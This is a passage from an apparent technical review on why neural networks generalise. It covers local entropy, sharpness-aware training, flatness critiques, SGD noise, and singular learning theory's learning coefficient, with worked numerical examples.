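Local entropy was added to the theory after the algorithms had already succeeded, but it also led to predictions that could have failed. For a student learning from a teacher, the calculation gives a lower error in dense regions than for typical solutions, and the measured errors of one simple algorithm closely matched the calculation. Baldassi and colleagues also built a Monte Carlo search that maximises local entropy. It avoided getting trapped up to at least 0.65 patterns per weight, while ordinary simulated annealing took a time that grew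 exponentially with the size of the problem.

Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved part of this picture in *Binary perceptron*, showing that when there are few patterns per weight, a rare connected cluster of solutions stretches across almost the whole space and an efficient algorithm finds solutions in it. Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues (2023) studied a symmetric version of the problem in *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*. They found that rare high-margin solutions belong to large clusters, even though most solutions are isolated.

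The clusters stop helping before the network reaches capacity. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina, 2026) estimates that they break up at about 0.784 patterns per weight. Beyond that point, groups of solutions can be very close together or far apart but not at intermediate distances, which blocks algorithms whose output changes little when the data change slightly. According to *Binary perceptron computational gap* (2025), it is not yet known whether such gaps explain hardness in general.

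Adding temperature does not fix the problem with counting all solutions equally. If the energy is the number of misclassified patterns, Malatesta and colleagues find that typical configurations stay isolated at every temperature, because the energy jumps whenever a pattern crosses the decision boundary. If the penalty instead grows smoothly from zero, for example in proportion to how far a pattern is on the wrong side of the boundary, the isolation disappears at any temperature above zero. Both energies have the same perfect solutions, so the equilibrium picture of the landscape depends on a choice that does not change the task.

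Accepting some training errors can still help an algorithm. In the hard phase of the teacher–student problem, where GAMP cannot find the teacher, wide regions with a few training errors remain. Malatesta and colleagues reached these regions with a message-passing algorithm, and the students they found there generalised well.

### Training methods that seek wide basins

Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, extended local entropy to networks with continuous weights. Their method maximises

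F(w, γ) = ln ∫ exp(−L(w′) − γ|w − w′|²/2) dw′

where γ sets how far from w the integral looks. For a one-dimensional parabolic basin with curvature h, the value of −F at the bottom is L_min + ½ ln(h + γ) plus a constant. In the first section's two-basin example, this favours the wide basin when γ is below about 446. Above that, the deeper basin wins, as it does under the ordinary loss.

The integral is too hard to calculate for a real network, but calculating its gradient requires only the average position of w′. Entropy-SGD estimates this average with 5 to 20 steps of noisy gradient descent around the current weights, then moves the weights towards it.

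Entropy-SGD's gains were small at best. On CIFAR-10 its error was slightly higher than SGD's, at 7.81% against 7.71%. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, it reduced perplexity from 78.6 to 77.7, with computation equivalent to 25 passes through the data instead of 55. It also reached a lower training loss than the standard methods, so these experiments do not show a network accepting a higher loss in exchange for a wider minimum. Chaudhari and colleagues' proof of better generalisation assumes that the Hessian has no eigenvalues near zero. They call this "admittedly unrealistic", since about 94% of the eigenvalues they measured in one network were close to zero.

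Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, has had more practical success. It minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Each update has two steps:

1. Move a distance ρ uphill along the gradient.
2. Compute the gradient there, and use it to update the original weights.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) takes about twice as much computation per update as SGD. For a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet for 400 passes, SAM reduced the error from 22.3% to 20.9%. On CIFAR-100, it reduced a wide residual network's error from 18.8% to 16.5%.

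It is less clear that flatness causes these gains. In 2022, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion showed that SAM's advantage depends on choosing the uphill step separately for small groups of examples. A single uphill step for the whole training set gave little benefit, although it targets the sharpness of the training loss more directly. In 2023, Kaiyue Wen, Zhiyuan Li and Tengyu Ma found two-layer networks in which some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, yet methods that minimise sharpness still find solutions that generalise well.

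### Changing the curvature without changing the function

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. A network with two weights, whose output is w_2 ReLU(w_1x) and whose target output is 1 for the input 1, can illustrate it. For positive weights the loss is ½(w_1w_2 − 1)², which is zero whenever w_1w_2 = 1. At such a point the curvature is w_2² along the first weight and w_1² along the second.

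Start at w_1 = w_2 = 1, then multiply the first weight by 10 and divide the second by 10:

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (w_1, w_2) | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| Curvature along w_1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Curvature along w_2 | 1 | 100 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Output for input 3 | 3 | 3 |

The largest curvature is 50 times as high, but the network's output is the same for every input, so its test error is unchanged. Dinh and colleagues proved that the same kind of rescaling can make a minimum of a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp, as long as its Hessian is not zero.

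Measuring volume directly has the same problem. In the example, the region where w_1w_2 is between 0.9 and 1.1 has an area of 0.46 between w_1 = 1 and w_1 = 10. Each further factor of ten adds another 0.46, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues showed that every minimum with nonzero weights in a ReLU network with one hidden layer has infinite volume in this sense. The claim that wide basins contain more volume therefore needs a rule for how much each part of weight space counts, such as a prior distribution or a weight penalty. The Hessian also has a zero eigenvalue along the curve w_1w_2 = 1, so the parabolic formula for volume fails. The local learning coefficient, which measures how fast volume shrinks as the tolerance on the loss tightens, is designed for such cases.

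One reply is to measure sharpness relative to the size of the weights. Multiplying each curvature in the table by the square of its weight gives 1 in all four cases. In 2021, Henning Petzka and colleagues proposed a measure that rescaling cannot change. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that studies using such measures have again linked flatness to generalisation.

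Another reply comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution Q. For n examples and any prior P chosen before seeing the data, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √([KL(Q, P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/(2n))

Flat directions make the divergence smaller because Q can be broad along them without raising the training error. Suppose P and Q are Gaussians with the same centre. A direction where Q is half as wide as P adds 0.3 to the divergence, while one where Q has to be a hundredth as wide adds 4.1. With 50,000 examples, a total divergence of 5,000 limits the gap between training and test error to about 22 percentage points.

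Rescaled versions of the same network can have different divergences from a fixed prior, but each gives a valid bound on the same function's behaviour, so one can use the lowest bound. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy applied a tighter form of the bound to a network that separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The bound guaranteed an error below about 16%, while the measured error was about 3%. It is informative, but too loose to rank well-trained networks.

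### What the correlations show

In 2019, Yiding Jiang and colleagues made the first very large comparison of measures for predicting generalisation, testing more than 40 of them on over 10,000 convolutional networks trained with different settings. Measures based on sharpness correlated most strongly with generalisation. The next year, Dziugaite and colleagues found that no measure predicted well under every change of settings.

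Later results gave less support to the idea that flatter minima generalise better. In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested scale-corrected sharpness on networks trained on ImageNet and on fine-tuned image and language models. Sharpness often correlated more strongly with the learning rate than with test error. In several cases, the sharper networks did better on data unlike their training data. A high learning rate can lower sharpness and separately improve generalisation, which would produce a correlation between the two even if sharpness had no effect on generalisation.

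*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* argues that flatter minima are not always preferable. If a task requires a complicated function, a network that fits it well may be sharper than a simpler network that fits it badly. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers have barely examined the correlation between flatness and generalisation for LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes large models by training small added matrices.

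### Whether noise selects flat minima

In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of noise directly. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with SGD, copied it at different times, and continued training each copy with full-batch gradient descent. Without noise, each copy descends into the valley it is already in.

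Copies made later ended in flatter valleys with lower test loss. After a certain time, all the copies misclassified nearly the same test images, which Yang and colleagues took as a sign that SGD had stopped moving between valleys. They repeated the experiment with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, running each combination 20 times. With stronger noise, this freezing came later in training and the final valleys were flatter.

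Their model shows why an equilibrium calculation would miss this. It has two equally deep valleys whose noise is proportional to their curvature. If the barrier is 12 times the local temperature in the flat valley and 6 times in the sharp one, the odds in favour of the flat valley are about 570 to 1. Doubling the noise reduces them to 28 to 1, so in a fixed landscape more noise weakens the preference. But the model's valleys flatten as training proceeds, and stronger noise lets the weights keep switching between them for longer. The network therefore settles in one valley later in training, when the preference for the flat one is stronger.

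The experiment supports the claim that noise leads to flatter minima much more strongly than the claim that flatter minima generalise better. Test accuracy varied only weakly across the settings. The improvement Yang and colleagues report is in the best of the repeated runs, and the best result can rise simply because results are more spread out. Rescaling ReLU weights also changes their flatness measure, and they attribute part of the flattening during full-batch training to this effect.

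The model relies on noise being stronger where the loss is steeper. The usual justification is that the noise covariance matches the Hessian. With fixed training labels, the match is exact only if the network is completely certain of those labels, which would take infinitely large weights. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, derived a different rule, in which noise depends on the squared curvature of each example's loss, averaged over examples. Suppose every example has curvature 1 in one direction, while in a second direction 1% of examples have curvature 100 and the rest have none. The Hessian has curvature 1 in both directions, but under this rule the noise variance is 100 times as large in the second.

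Zhang and colleagues found that, within single fully connected layers, noise variance grew as a power of curvature, with an exponent close to 1 for squared error and up to about 1.4 for cross-entropy. In the earlier example of two weights with curvatures 100 and 1, an exponent of 1.4 would make the steep direction about 630 times as hot as the shallow one, rather than 100 times. Steep valleys would then be even easier to leave, and the weights would be even further from a Gibbs distribution in the loss. The exponents varied between layers, and no single power law fitted all of them.

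### Generalisation without gradient noise

In 2021, Jonas Geiping and colleagues tested whether the noise in SGD is essential for good generalisation, using an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. SGD reached about 95.7% accuracy. Full-batch gradient descent, which removes the noise, reached only 75% in 300 steps and 87% in 3,000. Limiting the size of the gradients raised accuracy to about 94%, and adding a penalty on large gradients brought it level with SGD.

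Geiping and colleagues showed that random batches are unnecessary on CIFAR-10, but their result does not rule out a role for flatness. They replaced one effect of SGD with an explicit gradient penalty, which resembles the correction for SGD's finite step size and may also favour flat regions.

In a 2023 study, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues used no gradients and instead drew random weights repeatedly until a network classified every training example correctly. This is the zero-temperature Gibbs learning of perceptron theory, so which solution appears depends only on volume under the sampling distribution. On small image-classification tasks, the test accuracy was comparable to that of SGD.

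Random sampling works only for tiny datasets. If each guess had an even chance of classifying each of n two-class examples correctly, fitting them all would take about 2^n guesses, or four billion for 32 examples. In 2024, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein found that, on datasets this small, wider networks generalised better when SGD trained them but not when random sampling found them. Volume alone therefore did not explain the benefit of width.

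In a 2020 study, Chris Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with Bayesian sampling on larger datasets. They trained the same network many times, often on 10,000 images, and recorded its predicted labels for 100 test images. Each set of predictions counted as one function. They then estimated how often a Bayesian sampler would produce each function. The two frequencies correlated strongly over several orders of magnitude, although batch size and the choice of optimiser also had some effect. The tasks had only two classes, and the researchers estimated most of the Bayesian probabilities from infinitely wide networks rather than from the volumes of the networks they trained.

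The volume of a function differs from the width of a basin because it includes every setting of the weights that gives the same predictions, wherever those settings lie. In 2021, Shuofeng Zhang and colleagues compared how well the two quantities track test error. Local flatness tracked it for networks trained with SGD, but the correlation could break down with other optimisers. The function's estimated volume still tracked test error in those cases.

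## Singular learning theory: free energy near degenerate solutions

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory (SLT) for models with flat directions, such as neural networks. It uses the learning coefficient in place of curvature to calculate the free energy of a solution when there are many examples.

### Where the parabola fails

The parabolic approximation treats a basin as infinitely wide in any direction of zero curvature, such as the direction along the curve w_1w_2 = 1 in the previous section's two-weight network.

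In *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Jesse Hoogland (2023) distinguishes flat directions that exist at almost all weights, such as those from rescaling ReLU neurons, from flat directions that exist only at particular weights. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output, so a neuron with 100 inputs adds 100 flat directions. Training can create or remove flat directions of this second kind, so two solutions of the same network can have different numbers of them.

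A common fix is to add a small constant to every eigenvalue, but the estimated volume then depends on the constant. With 1,000 zero eigenvalues, changing the constant from 10^−4 to 10^−6 changes the logarithm of the volume by about 2,300. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) say in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* that Zhang, Saxe and colleagues misapplied the parabolic approximation in their 2018 theory of energy–entropy competition.

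### The learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For a single weight w with loss w², this volume is the interval from −√ε to √ε, so V = 2ε^(1/2). For the loss w⁴, V = 2ε^(1/4). The exponent of ε is the learning coefficient λ, here 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. Dividing ε by 10,000 divides the first volume by 100 but the second by only 10.

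Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define λ for the neighbourhood of any local minimum by

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The multiplicity m is often 1 but can be larger where sets of solutions cross. The loss w_1²w_2², for example, is zero on both axes, and at the point where they cross λ is 1/2 and m is 2.

If d weights all have positive curvature, λ is d/2, while a completely flat direction adds nothing to λ. So 2λ acts as an effective number of weights. In the two-weight network, λ is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the curvatures at these points are very different. Lau and colleagues proved that no smooth, invertible change of variables alters λ, so the rescaling objection to flatness does not apply to it.

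Physically, the learning coefficient λ is the rate at which the average loss rises with temperature near a minimum. In a Gibbs distribution at a low temperature T, the partition function of the basin is proportional to T^λ when m is 1, so the average loss is λT above the minimum. A parabolic direction contributes T/2 to this excess, a quartic one T/4 and a flat one nothing.

### Watanabe's formula

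For n examples, the Bayesian posterior has temperature 1/n. Replacing T with 1/n in the partition function and taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy of a region around a solution with loss L:

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

The next terms are −(m−1) ln ln n and a term that depends on the prior and stays bounded as n grows. Watanabe proved the formula for the training loss, which varies between data samples. The posterior probability of the region is proportional to exp(−F).

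Suppose solution A has loss 0.10 and λ = 5, while solution B has loss 0.09 and λ = 50. Then

F_B − F_A = 45 ln n − 0.01n

The free energy of B minus that of A is +77 at n = 40,000, so the posterior is almost entirely at A. At n = 60,000 the difference is −105, and almost all the probability is at B. The free energies are equal near n = 48,600. From about 500 examples before that point to 500 after it, the odds go from roughly 100 to 1 for A to 100 to 1 for B. This is a phase transition in Bayesian learning, with the number of examples as the control parameter. The terms left out can shift the transition, and a constant difference of 10 in favour of A would delay it by about 1,100 examples.

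The first section's two basins both had λ = 1/2, so the entropy difference between them was always ln 10, whereas here it grows with ln n. But nL grows faster, so with enough data the solution with the lowest loss has the lowest free energy, and λ matters only when comparing solutions of equal loss.

### Measuring the coefficient in a trained network

Exact values of λ are known for very few networks. Lau and colleagues estimate it by heating a trained network slightly and measuring how much the loss rises. Starting from the trained weights w*, they sample from

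exp(−L(w)/T − γ|w − w*|²/2), with T = (ln n)/n

where L is the training loss and the second term is a tether that keeps the weights near w*. The estimate is the average rise in loss divided by T. For 50,000 examples, T is about 0.000216, so an average rise of 0.02 gives λ ≈ 92. The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), is Langevin dynamics with gradients from random batches.

The tether makes the estimate treat very shallow directions as flat. A parabolic direction with curvature h adds h/(2(h + γT)) to the estimate instead of 1/2. With γ = 1 in this example, a curvature of 0.1 adds 0.499, but one of 0.00001 adds only 0.022. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the tether ad hoc and notes that the sampler needs many passes through the data to reach equilibrium. Even in theory, λ depends on the size of the neighbourhood.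 *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that enlarging the neighbourhood can lower λ but never raise it, because the most degenerate solution inside it determines λ.

Linear networks with several layers are useful for testing estimates of λ because their exact coefficients are known. Lau and colleagues reported accurate estimates for such networks with up to 100 million weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that this test compared estimates at randomly generated solutions with the lowest possible λ for each network. That value is only a lower bound on the true λ at a given solution. They constructed solutions with known coefficients and tested five samplers. At the step sizes where plain SGLD was right on average, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. A version that scales each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient was accurate over a wider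 range of step sizes. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a sampler of this kind for transformers.

In a small language model, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious warning, while the scaled version failed obviously when the step size was too large. No existing theorem guarantees that either works. The usual convergence proofs require that the gradient grow no faster than linearly, but the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient can grow faster than that when N is at least 2.

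The estimator can be wrong even for a simple model. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted polynomials to inputs from a short interval and found values of λ below half the number of coefficients. Very low curvature is a more likely cause than his suggestion that different coefficients can give the same function on such an interval, because two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. For inputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the coefficient of x^10 has a curvature of about 10^−7, which the sampler cannot distinguish from zero. His results for two-layer linear networks were closer to the theoretical values. With 100 inputs and full rank, his fitted curve gives about 4,440, compared with 5,000 in theory.

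For practical nonlinear networks, there are no exact local learning coefficients to compare the estimates with. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower estimates and higher test accuracy. As with flatness, these settings might affect the estimates and the accuracy separately.

### A predicted switch in a toy model

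Chen and colleagues tested Watanabe's formula on a network small enough for exact calculation. The network compresses six numbers into two and then reconstructs them, and in each example only one of the six is nonzero. Each input has a weight vector in the plane, and at many critical points of the loss these vectors form a regular polygon. The network represents five of the inputs when the polygon is a pentagon and all six when it is a hexagon.

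| Solution | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The hexagon fixes three more parameters, which raises λ by 3/2. It also has larger weights, which the Gaussian prior makes less likely, and this adds 2.75 to its free energy. The two solutions should therefore have equal free energy when

0.02055n = 1.5 ln n + 2.75

which gives n = 601. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for ten datasets at each size and saw the switch between 600 and 700 examples. This is the strongest quantitative test of the theory described here, because the losses and coefficients come from the model and not from the samples. Its weak point is the constant. Without the prior term the formula gives about 445, and the prediction leaves out other constants whose size is unknown.

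They also trained the network with SGD, starting near a four-sided solution so that changes would be easier to see. About a quarter of the 30 runs moved from one kind of solution to another. The loss stayed level near each known critical point and then dropped, while the estimate of λ jumped up. But they never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, the one switch they had confirmed in the posterior.

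They propose that every transition SGD makes has a Bayesian counterpart, though not the reverse. This condition is weak because, if the constants are equal, any move to lower loss and higher λ has a crossing point at some n. The hypothesis therefore mainly requires that λ rise when the loss falls. It does not predict when in training the move will happen.

### Stages in transformers and in reinforcement learning

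Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the estimate while training a language model with about 3 million weights and two attention layers. They divided training wherever the curve of λ levelled off, and then looked for changes in the network within each stage:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learned which token tends to follow which |
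| 900–6,500 | Learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Formed heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Completed the induction heads, which continue repeated patterns |

The researchers found no significant change in a fifth stage. Other random starting points gave similar divisions. The method found the boundaries without information about what the network was learning, which makes it useful for monitoring. But the theory did not predict the boundaries or what would happen between them, since the researchers matched abilities to stages afterwards. They also applied the estimator throughout training, although λ is defined only at a minimum.

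Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It learned this between steps 1,000 and 40,000. From then until step 320,000, λ fell while the network kept improving on typical inputs and got worse on unusually large ones. Many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero, which could explain part of the fall. They say that fully explaining these stages is still an open problem. If both the loss and λ are lower at the new solution, then, ignoring constant terms, its free energy is lower at every n. A Bayesian learner would then have preferred it from the start, so the formula gives no transition.

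Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the formula to agents that learn from rewards. They replaced the loss with regret, the difference between the best achievable average reward and the agent's own. This led them to predict that training would move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

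They tested it with an agent looking for cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random location in the rest. The agent first moved up or left with equal probability. It then learned a fixed route to the top-left region that passed through the cheese where possible, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimate of λ rose. The researchers derived the direction of change from the theory before testing it, but experiments with ordinary losses had already shown the same pattern. The researchers did not predict when the changes would occur.

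### Predicting training time and useful data

Lakkapragada tried to predict how long grokking takes. He trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the possible sums, and 168 of them grokked. He hypothesised that the delay grows exponentially with the drop in free energy between memorising and generalising. He reports the expected slope, but the points scatter widely around it. The sign of the free energy change is also unclear, because he defines the change as the earlier free energy minus the later one and then states that it is negative.

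The hypothesis borrows a law from chemistry in which the time a reaction takes depends on the height of the barrier, not on the energy difference between start and finish. A large drop can follow either a low barrier or a high one, so even measuring both end states perfectly might not predict the delay. Lakkapragada lists estimating the barrier as future work. In a second test, with 60 toy models of superposition, the slope changed sign depending on how he detected transitions, and he called the result inconclusive.

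In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 15 million weights to generate 16 × 16 grids in which a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. They sampled weights around the trained network to measure how its loss would respond to denser or sparser grids. From this, they predicted that sparse grids would make the path rule easier to learn. They then retrained the network, and it learned the rule faster on data weighted towards sparse grids. This supports the sampling method, but the quantity they measured was not λ.

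### From a Bayesian posterior to SGD

Watanabe's formula describes how a posterior changes as the number of examples grows, while most of the experiments follow SGD as the number of steps grows. In the worked example, the posterior favours A with 20,000 examples and B with 60,000, however long we sample from it. SGD could move from A to B with either dataset. A language model that sees each text once is closer to the Bayesian case, because each step brings new data, but SGD still does not draw its weights from the posterior.

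Hoogland favours the theory but, in a 2023 post, names this gap as his biggest source of doubt. Joar Skalse, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), is less worried about it because he considers SGD similar to Bayesian sampling in practice.

In August 2026, Larsson's *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* connected λ to motion during training, with a theorem about weights that start at zero loss and move under weak noise of equal strength in every direction. For example, the loss x⁴y² is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, λ is 1/2 on the x-axis, where the loss grows as y², and 1/4 on the y-axis, where it grows as x⁴.

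Suppose the weights start on the x-axis. At a given temperature they can stray from it by a distance proportional to 1/x², so they have more room near the origin. This produces an average drift of 2/x towards the origin, in units where the diffusion constant is 1. The drift grows without limit as x approaches 0, and once the weights reach the y-axis they stay on it. Entropy alone has moved them to a lower λ, at constant loss.

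Larsson showed that in general the equations for motion along the zero-loss set approach a limit in which the weights move towards solutions with lower λ. He did not prove that the random motion converges to this limit. The loss must also be analytic, which excludes ReLU networks. SGD's noise is uneven, and with squared error it disappears when the network fits every example, so the mechanism may not operate there. The theorem also does not explain the toy model or the grid agent, where λ rose as performance improved. It is more relevant to later stages in which λ falls.

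### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

Skalse's main objection is about generalisation. He argues that a function can have a low λ, meaning that many weight settings give nearly the same function, without being simple. His example is a polynomial of degree 4 with 15 weights, in which the constant term is one weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. He claims that x⁴ has a lower λ than the zero function, which is simpler.

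The example does not quite work, because λ is 5/2 for both functions if we measure the volume of weights that give nearly the same polynomial. Each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 in both cases. The zero function has the higher multiplicity, 11 against 7, so the formula gives it a slightly lower free energy.

His general point is still correct, as a model with one weight shows. Let f(x) = (1 + θ³)x². At θ = 0 the function is x², and the squared error grows as θ⁶, so λ is 1/6. At θ = −1 it is the zero function and λ is 1/2, so the more complicated function has the lower coefficient.

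A defender accepted in the comments that such models exist, and replied that λ measures how complex a function is to represent with a particular model, not the length of the shortest program that computes it. That answers the charge of inconsistency but does not explain why a low λ should help on the tasks people care about. Skalse thinks that low λ probably does go with simple functions in real networks, but he attributes this to most weight settings giving simple functions, an explanation that does not need Watanabe's formula. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, granted in another comment that the theory does not yet address what most people want to know. He would count the study of how weights map to functions as part of the theory.

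Skalse also objects that good generalisation is expected with unlimited data, so a theory of that limit does not address the main puzzle. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* adds that the formula's errors could be very large at realistic amounts of data, because networks have so many weights, and that the formula requires exact degeneracy. The loss w⁴ + 0.001w² shows how much the requirement of exact degeneracy can matter. Strictly, λ is 1/2, because the second term dominates close to zero. But the two terms are equal at a loss of about one millionth, so with far fewer than a million examples the posterior behaves as if λ were 1/4. The estimator counts nearly flat directions as flat, while a strict reading of the theory does not, so the estimate may be more useful for predictions at a realistic n.
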